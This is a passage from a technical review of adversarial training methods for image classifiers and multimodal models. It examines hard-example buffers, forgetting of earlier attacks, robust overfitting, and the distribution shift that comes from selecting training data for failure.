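Scores improve steadily from round to round, but the control trained on clean images accounts for much of the total gain. On HRBench-4K, it accounts for 7.6 of the 8.3 points, and the first round of attacks does slightly worse than clean images. The attacks matter more on VStar, where they add 5.5 points to the control's 3.8. The VStar percentages are consistent with a 238-question test, on which 5.5 points is 13 questions. Scores on five general benchmarks did not fall.

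Bao and colleagues also varied the selection rule, and their figures for the standard version match those of round 2. Training on all the edited images gave 76.5 percent on VStar and 70.8 percent on HRBench-4K. Training on only the hardest gave 73.1 and 69.9 percent, both lower than the clean control. This is the clearest multimodal evidence that a buffer of only the hardest cases can hurt performance, but it comes from reinforcement learning and may not apply to supervised training like UniGame's.

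Using fresh examples may matter less than the design of AOT implies. Bao and colleagues trained other models on the images that they had selected for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Qwen3-VL-8B's score on VStar rose from 79.0 to 86.6 percent, compared with 81.9 percent after training on clean images. The attacker had not been trained against Qwen3-VL-8B, and the program had not measured which images were hard for that model. If examples can help a different model, they may also remain useful to the same model after it has changed, and discarding them all after one round could be wasteful. The main results don't include a test of the final defender on the first round's edits, so it is unknown whether AOT causes the defender to forget earlier attacks.

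### DUEL stores nothing

*DUEL* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses each attack example in only one training step. Two copies of the same vision-language model play against each other. The Challenger writes a true claim about an image, then changes it as little as possible to make it false. The Solver judges both claims three times each. Training updates the Solver at every step and the Challenger at every second step.

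The Challenger earns more when the Solver does badly, plus a bonus for keeping the two claims close:

$$R_{\text{stealth}}=\exp(-5d)$$

Here d is the number of word-level edits divided by the length of the longer claim. If the Challenger changes "the red bar is taller than the blue bar" to "the red bar is shorter than the blue bar", it edits one of nine words, so d is 0.11. The bonus is then 0.57, which adds 0.11 to the reward after it is multiplied by its weight of 0.2.

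Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average over eight benchmarks rose from 64.6 to 66.0 percent. Most of the gain came from making the false claim close to the true one. When the Challenger wrote the false claim without reference to the true one, the average was again 64.6, so fresh examples alone did not raise it. Without the bonus for closeness, the average was 65.1. Using 12,000 images instead of 1,000 raised the average over six benchmarks by only 0.3 points.

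DUEL has no difficulty filter and no validity check. The program treats the first claim as true and the second as false. If the Challenger mistakenly writes a false "true" claim, a Solver that correctly rejects it loses reward and the Challenger gains. Two identical claims would even earn the full closeness bonus, although the Solver could not be right about both. Nothing in the published algorithm prevents either case. Early in training, the Solver judged only about 40 percent of claims correctly, below the 50 percent expected from guessing. The Challenger may have found real blind spots, but wrong labels would have the same effect.

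Qiu and colleagues also changed the reward so that training continues when all of the Solver's attempts agree. The reward for an attempt is

$$R=\pm\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log p_i\right)$$

with a plus sign for a correct judgement and a minus sign for a wrong one, where $p_i$ is the probability of the i-th of the T tokens that the Solver wrote. The rewards now differ even between attempts with the same verdict. But if every attempt is wrong, the most confident one has the smallest penalty, and group-relative training makes it more likely. The formula therefore strengthens confident errors on exactly the cases that the Solver can't yet solve, although the paper describes the reward as penalising them. Replacing it with plain right-or-wrong rewards lowered the average by 0.6 points, so it was still useful overall.

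By step 2,000 the Solver's accuracy had settled at about 65 percent. Qiu and colleagues interpret the Challenger's remaining success as a sign of lasting pressure. But the Challenger could also keep succeeding by returning to earlier attacks that the Solver had forgotten. Testing the Solver on a small archive of early claims, kept out of training, would distinguish these explanations.

### Stronger attacks displaced weaker ones

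Researchers had already seen this kind of forgetting in image classifiers. In *Curriculum Adversarial Training*, Cai, Du and colleagues (2018) trained networks on attacks of increasing strength, measured by the number of PGD steps. Training moved to the next strength when accuracy had not improved for ten epochs.

On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, accuracy against PGD(6) rose to almost 100 percent by the end of the lesson on PGD(7), then fell below 10 percent during the lesson on PGD(9). The network may have failed against six steps while withstanding nine because the step sizes differ. Cai and colleagues defined PGD(k) to take steps of size ε/k, so PGD(6) changes pixels in multiples of ε/6 and PGD(9) in multiples of ε/9. The network may have learned to recognise the pattern of each attack instead of becoming less sensitive to small changes. The accuracy of almost 100 percent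 also suggests this, because an ordinarily trained network scored only 95.7 percent on clean SVHN images.

Cai and colleagues remedied this with batch mixing, in which each batch at strength l contains equal numbers of examples from every strength from 0 (clean images) to l. They then measured the share of test images on which no attack at any of the trained strengths succeeded.

| Dataset and network | Strongest attack only (%) | All strengths mixed (%) |
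|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 67.5 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-161 | 63.9 | 73.1 |
| SVHN, ResNet-50 | 10.7 | 79.0 |
| SVHN, DenseNet-161 | 8.3 | 65.2 |

Batch mixing uses each old attack to make new examples against the current network instead of storing old images, so the examples are never out of date. It also needs only half as many attack steps as a batch made entirely at the highest strength, l, because the average strength in a mixed batch is l/2. A buffer could similarly store the settings of its earlier attacks, or old copies of a trained attacker, and generate a few examples from each. For UniGame this would take little memory, because the perturber is tiny compared with the model it attacks.

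The networks trained with mixed batches did not forget the attacks in the curriculum, but they withstood attacks on fewer than 3 percent of images when the tests included stronger versions of PGD and other methods. Cai and colleagues raised this to between 66 and 76 percent by rounding pixel values to 4 bits before classification. Those figures may overstate the improvement, because rounding can hide the gradients that PGD follows without removing the weakness, and other researchers had already broken defences that relied on rounding alone.

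### Forgetting under a single attack

A model can forget earlier adversarial examples even if the attack never changes, because adversarial training computes each epoch's examples from the current parameters. As the parameters change, the distribution of the examples changes too, and the model doesn't see the earlier ones again. Wang and Ding (2025), in *Exploring the Forgetting in Adversarial Training*, compare this with continual learning, in which a model learns a series of tasks and tends to forget the earlier ones.

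They divided the training of image classifiers into five equal stages. From each stage they saved the adversarial examples that the network classified correctly at the time, and they tested the finished network on these fixed sets. Accuracy on each set therefore started at 100 percent.

| Dataset | Stage 1 (%) | Stage 2 (%) | Stage 3 (%) | Stage 4 (%) | Stage 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.4 | 91.4 | 89.2 | 90.7 | 90.2 |
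| CIFAR-100 | 77.7 | 87.9 | 88.3 | 89.3 | 89.4 |
| SVHN | 88.6 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 92.9 | 90.2 |
| TinyImageNet | 59.0 | 81.5 | 80.7 | 81.1 | 75.8 |

The finished networks misclassified roughly a tenth to a quarter of the examples they had once got right. Part of this loss arises because the sets contain only those earlier successes, so any change in the network can only lower the score, and examples that it got wrong at first and right later don't count. On CIFAR-10 the loss is about the same for stage 5 as for stage 1, which looks more like the effect of constant small changes in the network than the gradual forgetting of earlier training. Age matters more on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, where the loss was largest for stage 1. A buffer that keeps a few examples from every stage would help with either kind of loss, but these results give little support for a buffer that favours only the oldest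 examples.

Wang and Ding's own remedy, AMS, stores old networks instead of old examples. It saves a copy of the network every 20 epochs. These copies act as teachers, and the current network learns to match their outputs on the current adversarial examples:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}+\frac{\lambda}{\sum_j w_j}\sum_j w_j\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(h_j(x')\,\|\,h(x')\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is the usual adversarial loss, x′ is an adversarial example, $h_j$ is teacher j, h is the current network, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart the predicted probabilities of the teacher and the current network are. The weight $w_j$ is the probability that teacher j assigns to the correct label. If three teachers assign it 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, their shares of the influence are 60, 30 and 10 percent. Adversarially trained networks are often wrong, and equal weights would pass on their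 mistakes.

On CIFAR-10, AMS raised a small network's accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, from 47.7 to 51.6 percent. Nearly all of the continual-learning methods that Wang and Ding tried, including several that replay stored examples, also helped somewhat. With a larger network and TRADES, a form of adversarial training that balances clean and robust accuracy, AMS raised accuracy from 53.0 to 54.3 percent. A running average of the network's own weights achieved more than half of this gain without any teachers, reaching 53.8 percent. When training included a million generated images, AMS added only 0.7 points to a different baseline. AMS also reduced the drop in robust accuracy between the best and the final checkpoint from 3.3 points to about 0.5, and Wang and Ding suggest that forgetting may be one cause of robust overfitting.

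Ten complete copies of a large multimodal model would take a lot of memory. But a method like UniGame changes only small adapters in the answering model, so it could save just the adapters and load them one at a time. Each teacher still needs a forward pass on every attack image.

The replay methods in the comparison generally fill their memory by reservoir sampling, which ignores hardness. The n-th example enters a memory of K places with probability K/n and replaces a random entry, so every example seen so far has the same chance of being in the memory. After 10,000 attack images, a memory of 50 would contain about 25 from the first half of training, whereas a buffer ranked by current loss might contain none. A buffer could easily combine the two rules by reserving some places for the cases that are hard now and filling the rest with a random sample of past examples.

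### Storing examples or only their statistics

In continual adversarial training, attacks arrive one after another, and the model no longer trains on the earlier ones. SSEAT, a method from 2024, keeps a buffer of past examples and also trains the updated model to imitate the previous one. Wang, Wang and Qian (2025), in *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training*, avoid the buffer because stored images take up memory and may be private. Their method, DDeR, gives each attack its own router, a small layer that chooses among shared sets of adapters on a frozen CLIP model. A selector picks the router for each image because the attack type is unknown when the model is in use.

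The selector must remember what earlier attacks looked like. For each attack k, DDeR stores the mean $\mu_k$ and covariance $\Sigma_k$ of the image features, and generates artificial features when it needs examples:

$$f=\mu_k+L_k z,\qquad \Sigma_k=L_kL_k^{\top}$$

where z is random noise from a standard normal distribution. With features of 512 numbers, the mean and covariance take about a megabyte per attack, as much as seven uncompressed images at 224 pixels. This is compact, but it preserves only the general shape of an attack. A rare failure, such as one miscounted object, disappears into the average, and a hard-example buffer exists to keep such cases.

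The table shows results on ImageNet after training on five attacks in sequence, starting with FGSM, a one-step attack, and ending with DeepFool. The plain method trains a model adversarially with PGD, then fine-tunes it on the attacks while training it to match its earlier version.

| Method | What it keeps | FGSM (%) | DeepFool (%) | Clean (%) | Training memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Earlier model | 46.7 | 39.0 | 60.1 | 22.5 |
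| SSEAT | Examples and earlier model | 56.8 | 59.1 | 61.0 | 32.5 |
| DDeR | Feature statistics and some old parameters | 68.6 | 69.8 | 70.3 | 19.4 |

SSEAT, the buffer method, leads the plain method by 20 points on the last attack and 10 on the first. If the buffer helped mainly by preventing forgetting, the lead should be larger on the first attack. SSEAT probably also benefits from other differences in training. DDeR's lead is similarly unclear as evidence against buffers, because its separate routers and frozen CLIP model change much more than the form of storage. In DDeR's ablation, adding the selector raised FGSM accuracy from 54.2 to 63.9 percent, and adding the stored statistics raised it to 68.6 percent.

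DDeR's accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255 is 67.4 percent, only three points below its clean accuracy. The adversarially trained transformer of Rebuffi and colleagues lost more than 20 points on ImageNet at half that perturbation size. DDeR's small gap suggests that the test images were not optimised against the finished model. The results also may not cover an attacker who knows about the selector and tries to send an image to the wrong router.

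The order of the attacks also affects how much a buffer helps. Another experiment began with a strong 50-step attack at 16/255 and ended with a weak 20-step attack at 8/255, an order that makes forgetting more severe. After the full sequence, SSEAT classified 21.8 percent of images correctly under the first attack, the plain method 22.7 percent, and DDeR 24.1 percent. The stored examples gave no advantage here over imitating the earlier model alone.

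## Training on the hardest cases: evidence from image classifiers

Besides forgetting old attacks, a model can memorise the attack images it trains on without becoming harder to fool. In image classifiers this appears as robust overfitting. In *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and cut the learning rate to a tenth at epoch 100. Under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255, robust accuracy on test images peaked at 52.3 percent and ended at 44.4 percent. Rice, Wong and Kolter had described the pattern in 2020 and found that the usual remedies for overfitting worked no better than stopping training early.

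Researchers disagree about whether the hardest training images or the easy ones cause the decline. A hard-example buffer concentrates training on the hardest images and leaves out the easy ones, which is the wrong choice if the hardest images are the cause but may help if the easy ones are.

### The 10,000 hardest images

The most direct test comes from Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*. They recorded the loss on each training image's adversarial version in every epoch, and defined the image's difficulty by rank:

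$$d(x)=P\big(\bar L(x)>\bar L(\tilde x)\big)+\tfrac12 P\big(\bar L(x)=\bar L(\tilde x)\big)$$

Here $\bar L$ is the average loss over all epochs and $\tilde x$ is a randomly chosen training image, so an image harder than 90 percent of the others has a difficulty of about 0.9. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021) used the opposite scale in the first version of the paper, and the sample pictures in the final version still have the old numbers.

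The difficulty ranking of images depends on the attack. Difficulty under PGD differed from difficulty on clean images by 0.17 on average, compared with 0.09 between repeated PGD runs. The easiest images are typical views of their class, while the hardest are more varied, and some are ambiguous or mislabeled.

Liu and colleagues then trained new networks for 200 epochs on the 10,000 easiest, 10,000 random or 10,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images, with equal numbers from each class, and tested them on the whole test set. With PGD training at 8/255, networks trained on the random images showed the usual robust overfitting, while those trained on the easiest images showed none. With the hardest images, robust accuracy stayed near 10 percent, the level of guessing among ten classes. Training for 600 epochs or changing the optimiser did not help.

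Ordinary training on the hardest images worked much better, as did adversarial training with a one-step attack. One-step training resembles ordinary training in that it doesn't make a network truly robust. The harm from hard images also grew with the perturbation budget.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, ran a similar experiment and reported exact figures.

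| Training images | Ordinary training: clean accuracy (%) | PGD training: clean accuracy (%) | PGD training: robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 easiest | 78.5 | 61.6 | 39.6 |
| 10,000 hardest | 77.6 | 19.9 | 8.7 |

The hardest images were almost as useful as the easiest for ordinary classification, but on their own they were useless for adversarial training.

The hardest images can still be useful in a larger set. When Liu and colleagues started from the 10,000 easiest images and added progressively harder ones, robust accuracy improved, provided that they stopped training early. They also trained on all 50,000 images and tracked the loss on ten groups of increasing difficulty. The loss fell first on the easiest group. Late in training, it fell fastest on the harder groups, while robust error on test images rose. The timing suggests that fitting the hard images causes the overfitting,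 but this is only a correlation, because the learning rate drops at about the same point.

### What the theorems explain

Liu and colleagues support the experiments with two theoretical results. For a linear classifier, they assume that the data come in groups and that each point in group k follows a normal distribution centred on $y r_k\eta$. The label y is +1 or −1, η is a fixed direction of length one, and $r_k$ is the typical distance from the boundary between the classes, so a small $r_k$ means a hard group. The classifier trains on points from one group, l. The points must have many more dimensions than there are training examples, and they must remain separable under attack. With high probability, the robust error on all groups is then

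$$R(r_l,\varepsilon)=\sum_k p_k\,\Phi\big(r_k\,g(r_l)-\varepsilon\big)$$

where $p_k$ is the share of group k in the test data, Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x, and ε is the budget. The function g measures how closely the learned direction matches η, and it increases with $r_l$. Easier training points therefore give a better direction and a lower error.

As an invented example, suppose that all test points have r = 2 and that g is 0.9 after training on easy points and 0.6 after training on hard ones.

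| Budget ε | Error after easy points (%) | Error after hard points (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6 | 11.5 | 7.9 |
| 1 | 21.2 | 42.1 | 20.9 |
| 3 | 88.5 | 96.4 | 7.9 |

Under Liu and colleagues' formula, the gap grows with the budget at first, then shrinks once the attack succeeds on most test points. This contradicts their statement that the gap always grows with the budget.

The linear result also doesn't explain the main experimental finding, that PGD training failed on the hardest images when ordinary training succeeded. This is because adversarial and ordinary training end with the same boundary direction in the linear setting.

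The other result applies to nonlinear models and uses a different notion of difficulty: σ², the average variance of the label given the input. A hard group here is one with ambiguous or noisy labels. The result concerns the model's Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in its output and the change in its input that caused it. For a model with many parameters, the lower bound is approximately

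$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\gtrsim\frac{\gamma}{2^7}\sqrt{\frac{nm}{b\,c\,\log(4WJ/\gamma)}},\qquad \gamma=\sigma^2+h^2-C$$

n is the number of training examples, m the number of input dimensions and b the number of parameters. C is the training loss under attack, and h measures how far an attack within the budget can move the output. The remaining letters are constants of the data and the model, and γ must not be negative. Noisier labels, a larger budget and a lower training loss all raise the bound, so a model that fits noisy labels under attack must be more sensitive to small changes.

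However, the size of the bound is uninformative. With c and the logarithm set to 1, it is below 0.03 for 10,000 CIFAR-10 images of 3,072 values each and a ResNet-18 with 11 million parameters. Measurements by Liu and colleagues give better support. They estimated upper limits on the constant of about 145,000 after PGD training on the easiest images, 936,000 on random ones and 5.7 million on the hardest.

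### Removing hard images or softening their labels

Lee and colleagues tested the effect of removing hard images from the training set, measuring hardness by how often the network misclassified an image during training. Removing the 10,000 hardest images raised robust accuracy from 51.8 to 53.4 percent but lowered clean accuracy from 87.2 to 84.7 percent. Removing the 10,000 easiest lowered robust accuracy to 49.7 percent. In ordinary training, removing hard images late in the run also helped, but less.

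They attribute the difference to the attack, which increases the difficulty of hard examples more than that of easy ones. Suppose a classifier with a sigmoid output places an easy example 4 units inside the correct side of the boundary and a hard one 1 unit inside. It gives the wrong class a probability of 0.02 for the easy example and 0.27 for the hard one. An attack that moves both 1 unit towards the boundary raises these probabilities to 0.05 and 0.50. Lee and colleagues argue that a network can then fit the hard example only by memorising its label.

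To test this, they trained one network with the 5,000 hardest images and one without them. Accuracy on those images under attack reached almost 100 percent in the first network and was 0 percent in the second. The 0 percent is not surprising, because they had selected images that networks tend to get wrong. More convincingly, when they replaced the labels of the 5,000 hardest images with random ones, robust accuracy on the test set hardly changed, so the original labels had contributed little to it. They also proved that adding hard examples always lowers robust accuracy in a simplified model, but this follows largely from the model's assumption that hard examples contain no feature that survives an attack.

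Removing hard images requires a cut-off, and the best one varies. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, robust accuracy rose until about a fifth of the images were gone and then declined. Lee and colleagues therefore proposed difficulty proportional label smoothing (DPLS), which keeps every image but makes the training target less certain for hard ones. The target probability for the correct class is

$$q_i=1-(1-\lambda)\,s_i$$

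where $s_i$ is the difficulty of image i, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and λ is the target for the hardest image. With λ = 0.8, an image of difficulty 0.5 has a target of 0.9, and the nine wrong classes share the remaining 0.1. The lowest possible loss on that image is then 0.54 instead of 0, so the network gains nothing by becoming completely certain.

The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under adaptive auto attack, a strong attack similar to AutoAttack.

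| Budget | Standard training (%) | Hardest tenth removed (%) | DPLS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 83.0 | 82.7 | 84.5 |
| 4/255 | 72.0 | 72.6 | 74.0 |
| 8/255 | 51.8 | 52.6 | 54.0 |

Removing hard images was slightly harmful at the smallest budget, while DPLS helped at all three budgets. At 8/255, DPLS lowered clean accuracy by less than 0.1 points. Spreading the same amount of smoothing evenly over all images gave 52.0 percent, so most of the benefit came from directing the smoothing at the hard images.

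Liu and colleagues also recommend using hard examples more gently instead of discarding them. They tested two ways of doing this, added to Zheng and colleagues' method, which saves time by reusing old alterations. Weighting each example by the probability the network gives its correct label under attack raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.5 to 46.2 percent. Replacing most of each fixed label with a running average of the network's predictions raised it to 51.2 percent. These averages also change the targets for easy images, but much less.

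### Overfitting on small losses

Yu and colleagues reached an apparently opposite conclusion. They left examples out of training according to each example's current loss. The network still overfitted when they left out large-loss examples from epoch 100 onwards, but not when they left out small-loss examples from the start.

Some small-loss examples were already easy before the learning rate dropped, while others became easy only afterwards. Yu and colleagues traced the overfitting mainly to the second group. They suggest that the attack on these images becomes too weak as the network improves, and that training on them then does harm.

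Their remedy, minimum loss constrained adversarial training (MLCAT), keeps these examples but raises their loss. On CIFAR-10 it raises every loss below 1.5, which means a probability above 0.22 for the correct class. "Small loss" therefore includes many images that the network is unsure about and some that it gets wrong.

MLCAT has two versions. Weight perturbation temporarily shifts the network's parameters in a direction that raises the loss on small-loss examples, and computes the update at the shifted parameters. Loss scaling scales each small loss up to 1.5, so an example with a loss of 0.15 counts ten times as much. The table gives the robust accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

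| Training | PGD, best (%) | PGD, final (%) | AutoAttack, best (%) | AutoAttack, final (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 52.3 | 44.4 | 48.0 | 42.1 |
| Weight perturbation | 58.5 | 57.7 | 50.7 | 50.3 |
| Loss scaling | 56.9 | 56.9 | 28.1 | 26.9 |

Weight perturbation almost eliminated the late decline. Earlier work had found that perturbing the weights for all examples reduces overfitting, so targeting small losses may not account for all of the gain. But when Yu and colleagues reversed the adjustment and lowered the small losses further, robustness got worse.

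*Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (2022) confirms that MLCAT's weight perturbation keeps a network from becoming overconfident. Late in standard adversarial training, more than 40 percent of training examples had a loss below 0.5, compared with 20 percent under MLCAT. Adding a loss on clean images raised clean accuracy but lowered robust accuracy and increased the share of examples with small losses. Mixing clean examples into the batches, as buffer methods do, may therefore not prevent robust overfitting.

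### Extra weight for difficult examples: MART and GAIRAT

Misclassification aware adversarial training (MART), from 2020, puts more emphasis on images that the network gets wrong before any attack. Its loss is

$$L=\mathrm{BCE}\big(p(x'),y\big)+\lambda\,\big(1-p_y(x)\big)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)$$

where x is the clean image, x′ its adversarial version, and p the network's predicted probabilities. BCE is a form of cross-entropy that also penalises the most likely wrong class. The factor $1-p_y(x)$ is 0.1 for a clean image whose correct class has a probability of 0.9, and 0.8 for one at 0.2.

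MART gives hard images extra weight only in the last term of its loss, which penalises the network for answering differently with and without the attack. A network that takes a blurry cat for a dog can avoid this penalty by answering "dog" both times. The extra weight therefore doesn't push the network harder towards the correct labels, so MART doesn't contradict Liu and colleagues.

MART's advantage also depends on the attack. In tests by Lee and colleagues, a MART network scored 59.1 percent under PGD, compared with 56.4 percent for standard adversarial training. Under a stronger adaptive attack, MART scored 52.2 percent and standard training 51.8 percent. The figures come from separate experiments, so small differences in training may affect the comparison. Adding DPLS to MART raised its score under the stronger attack by one point.

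Geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training (GAIRAT), from 2021, is a clearer test of emphasizing hard cases. It gives more weight to images that take fewer PGD steps to fool the network, which it treats as closer to the decision boundary, where the network's answer changes. GAIRAT looked strong under ordinary PGD. But in the same year, Hitaj and colleagues multiplied the network's raw class scores by a constant before computing the attack, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 55 to 44 percent.

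Multiplying the scores by a positive constant doesn't change which class is highest, but it changes the direction of the attack. Suppose the correct class has a score of 0.3 and two wrong classes have 0.2 and 0.0. PGD moves the image towards the wrong classes in proportion to their probabilities, here about 1.2 to 1, so it moves towards both. Multiplying the scores by ten raises the ratio to 7.4 to 1, and the attack then moves mainly towards the class that is easiest to reach. AutoAttack includes a loss that is unaffected by the scale of the scores, so it doesn't require finding the right constant.

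Yu's loss scaling casts doubt on Liu and colleagues' view that GAIRAT's failure is evidence against emphasising hard examples. Loss scaling gives extra weight to easy examples, and it failed even more badly, with 56.9 percent accuracy under PGD and 28.1 percent under AutoAttack. Uneven weights can apparently make PGD overestimate robustness whichever examples they favour, but they don't always, since Liu and colleagues' own weights improved accuracy under AutoAttack. A buffer that draws its hardest entries more often also weights examples unevenly, so PGD alone is not a sufficient test of it.

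### Gentler attacks on hard images

Another approach makes the attacks milder instead of changing the weights. Friendly adversarial training, introduced in 2020, stops PGD soon after it has fooled the network instead of using all the steps to raise the loss. If the network first misclassifies an image at the third of ten steps, it trains on a version close to the one from that step. Images near the decision boundary therefore receive weaker attacks than images far from it.

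Sitawarin, Chakraborty and Wagner (2021), in *SAT*, combine early stopping with a schedule. (Their abbreviation means smooth adversarial training. Liu and colleagues use the same letters for a different method.) The more successful of their two versions, P-SAT, measures difficulty by a gap in probability:

$$\psi(x)=\max_{j\ne y}p_j(x)-p_y(x)$$

The gap is −1 when the network is certain of the correct class and 1 when it is certain of a wrong one. PGD stops on an image once the gap exceeds a limit that rises from 0 to 1 during training. With two classes, this is the same as capping the loss the attack can reach. The cap is 0.69 when the limit is 0, 1.39 when it is 0.5 and 3.00 when it is 0.9, and there is no cap when the limit is 1. Curriculum Adversarial Training also strengthens its attacks over time, but it adds the same number of steps for every image.

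The table shows results for the smaller of the two CIFAR networks and for Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. AutoAttack measured robust accuracy.

| Dataset and budget | Standard, clean (%) | P-SAT, clean (%) | Standard, robust (%) | P-SAT, robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 80.7 | 84.0 | 45.2 | 44.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 24/255 | 41.7 | 52.6 | 15.2 | 12.2 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 51.8 | 57.9 | 21.9 | 22.9 |
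| Imagenette, 16/255 | 49.1 | 72.2 | 28.0 | 31.3 |
| Imagenette, 24/255 | 42.6 | 62.2 | 21.1 | 20.0 |

P-SAT raised clean accuracy in all eight comparisons on photographs. Robust accuracy rose in four, once by only 0.02 points, and fell in the other four. The schedule therefore recovers clean accuracy more reliably than it improves robustness.

Sitawarin and colleagues' measurements give little support to their suspicion that overly difficult examples at the start of training cause overfitting. On CIFAR-10, the gap between robust accuracy on training and test images was 2.4 points with standard training and 2.3 with P-SAT, a difference well within the uncertainty. P-SAT did prevent some complete failures. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, standard training with a budget of 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1 produced a network that gave the same answer for every image, while P-SAT reached 97.9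 percent clean and 58.5 percent robust accuracy.

### Why hard and small-loss examples can both be responsible

Much of the disagreement comes from when each team measured difficulty. Liu and colleagues averaged the loss over the whole of training, while Yu and colleagues used the loss at the current step. An image with a loss of 3.0 for the first 100 epochs and 0.2 for the last 100 has an average loss of 1.6, which is high for CIFAR-10, yet at epoch 150 it is a small-loss example. Because its loss was higher before, it also belongs to the group that Yu and colleagues found most harmful. Both teams may have seen the same event, a network memorising images that it could not learn earlier.

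DPLS and MLCAT would both interrupt this process. DPLS gives hard images a target that the network can match without a fully confident prediction, and MLCAT keeps losses from falling towards zero. The network could still learn something from hard images under either method.

Leaving out the large-loss examples at epoch 100 didn't stop the overfitting, which conflicts with this account. If the hardest images were the only cause, the overfitting should have stopped. Perhaps the network then memorised images of medium difficulty, but neither team tested that.

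The experiments also test different things about hard images. Training only on them shows whether they are sufficient, and removing them shows whether training works better without them. A buffer instead changes their weight, and the effect depends on the images that remain. Neither Losch and colleagues nor MATE found a clear benefit from favouring the hardest cases.

Wrong labels explain part of the harm, because any method that selects examples by high loss also collects mislabeled ones, as the contamination calculation showed. They probably don't explain most of it here, because ordinary training on the 10,000 hardest images reached 77.6 percent accuracy on clean test images, which would hardly be possible if most of the labels were wrong. But adversarial training might be more sensitive to a small share of errors, and neither team repeated the subset experiment with corrected labels.

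On this account, a buffer's rule for removing entries matters as much as its rule for admitting them. Dropping an image once its current loss falls below a threshold is much like what Yu and colleagues did when they left out small losses. A buffer that keeps the original scores, as UniGame's seems to, lacks this safeguard.

### What carries over to large multimodal models

The near-chance result on the hardest images does not transfer directly to UniGame. Those classifiers started from random parameters and trained for 200 epochs on only the hardest fifth of the data, whereas UniGame starts from a trained model and gives clean examples two thirds of the nominal weight. Still, AOT's defender did worse than a clean-data control when it trained on only the hardest edited images, so starting from a pretrained multimodal model does not remove the risk.

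In the closest experiment with classifiers, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned adversarially trained networks for up to five epochs. Half of each batch came from the original data and half from additional images. The gentler version lowered the weight of hard examples and added a term that, like MART's, rewards consistent answers with and without the attack.

| Dataset | Before fine-tuning (%) | Standard, 5 epochs (%) | Gentler version, 5 epochs (%) |
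|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 52.0 | 55.5 | 57.0 |
| SVHN | 67.8 | 72.2 | 73.4 |

These are accuracies under AutoAttack. Most of the improvement came from the additional training, and the gentler treatment of hard examples added 1 to 2 points. After one epoch on SVHN, the lower weights alone made almost no difference. Another model labeled the additional CIFAR-10 images, so lower weights may have helped partly by reducing the influence of wrong labels.

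With standard fine-tuning, performance began to decline after about five epochs, so starting from a trained network doesn't prevent overfitting. The number of repetitions matters for a small buffer. Even two buffer images per step would repeat UniGame's stored images more often than Liu's networks saw each image in 200 epochs, unless new entries replaced them quickly. The persistently high loss on UniGame's stored images is weak evidence against memorisation, because memorised images should eventually have a low loss, but a steady supply of new entries could hide memorisation of the old ones.

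Softening the labels is harder to transfer to language models. With ten classes, DPLS can divide the remaining probability among nine plausible alternatives, but a language model chooses each token of its answer from tens of thousands, most of which make no sense after "What is the color of the train?" A running average of the model's own answers would be a more natural target, but it could preserve the mistake that the buffer is meant to correct.

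Early stopping transfers most easily, as long as the test uses new attack images that never enter the buffer. Testing on stored images could hide the kind of failure that Vishwamitra and colleagues saw in their meme classifier.

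## Distribution shift when training data are chosen for failure

A buffer can shift the training distribution even if the model never memorises a stored example, because a hardness threshold over-represents the kinds of question that are difficult for the model. No study of a unified multimodal model seems to have measured this shift. The closest evidence comes from image-text models trained on hard negatives and question-answering models trained on questions that people wrote to make a model fail.

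### How a threshold changes the mix

If candidates follow a distribution p(x) and the buffer admits those with a hardness score H(x) of at least τ, the admitted examples follow

$$q(x)=\frac{p(x)}{P(H\ge\tau)}\quad\text{if } H(x)\ge\tau,\qquad q(x)=0\ \text{otherwise}$$

If topic k makes up a share $\pi_k$ of the candidates and a fraction $a_k$ of them passes, its share of the buffer is

$$\frac{\pi_k a_k}{\sum_j \pi_j a_j}$$

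Suppose that 10 percent of candidates are counting questions, and that 60 percent of these pass the score threshold, compared with 20 percent of the others. Out of 1,000 candidates, 60 counting questions and 180 others enter the buffer, so counting questions make up 25 percent of it. If the buffer supplies a third of the training mix and counting questions remain 10 percent of the clean examples that supply the rest, their share of the training mix rises to ⅔ × 10 + ⅓ × 25 = 15 percent.

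A stricter threshold usually produces a larger shift. If counting questions make up 10 percent of candidates, and 10 percent of them pass compared with 1 percent of the others, counting fills 53 percent of the buffer. As with invalid examples, a quantile threshold limits this shift, unlike a small ranked buffer. A quantile threshold that admits 40 percent of candidates can raise a topic's share from 10 percent to at most 25 percent.

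Selecting for failure shifts the distribution of answers as well as topics. Suppose "yes" and "no" are correct equally often, but the model is biased towards "yes" and fails on 10 percent of the questions where "yes" is right and 40 percent of those where "no" is right. If the buffer admits only failures, "no" is the correct answer to 80 percent of its yes-or-no questions. Training on these questions helps correct the model's bias at first, but too much of it could teach the model to answer "no" regardless of the picture.

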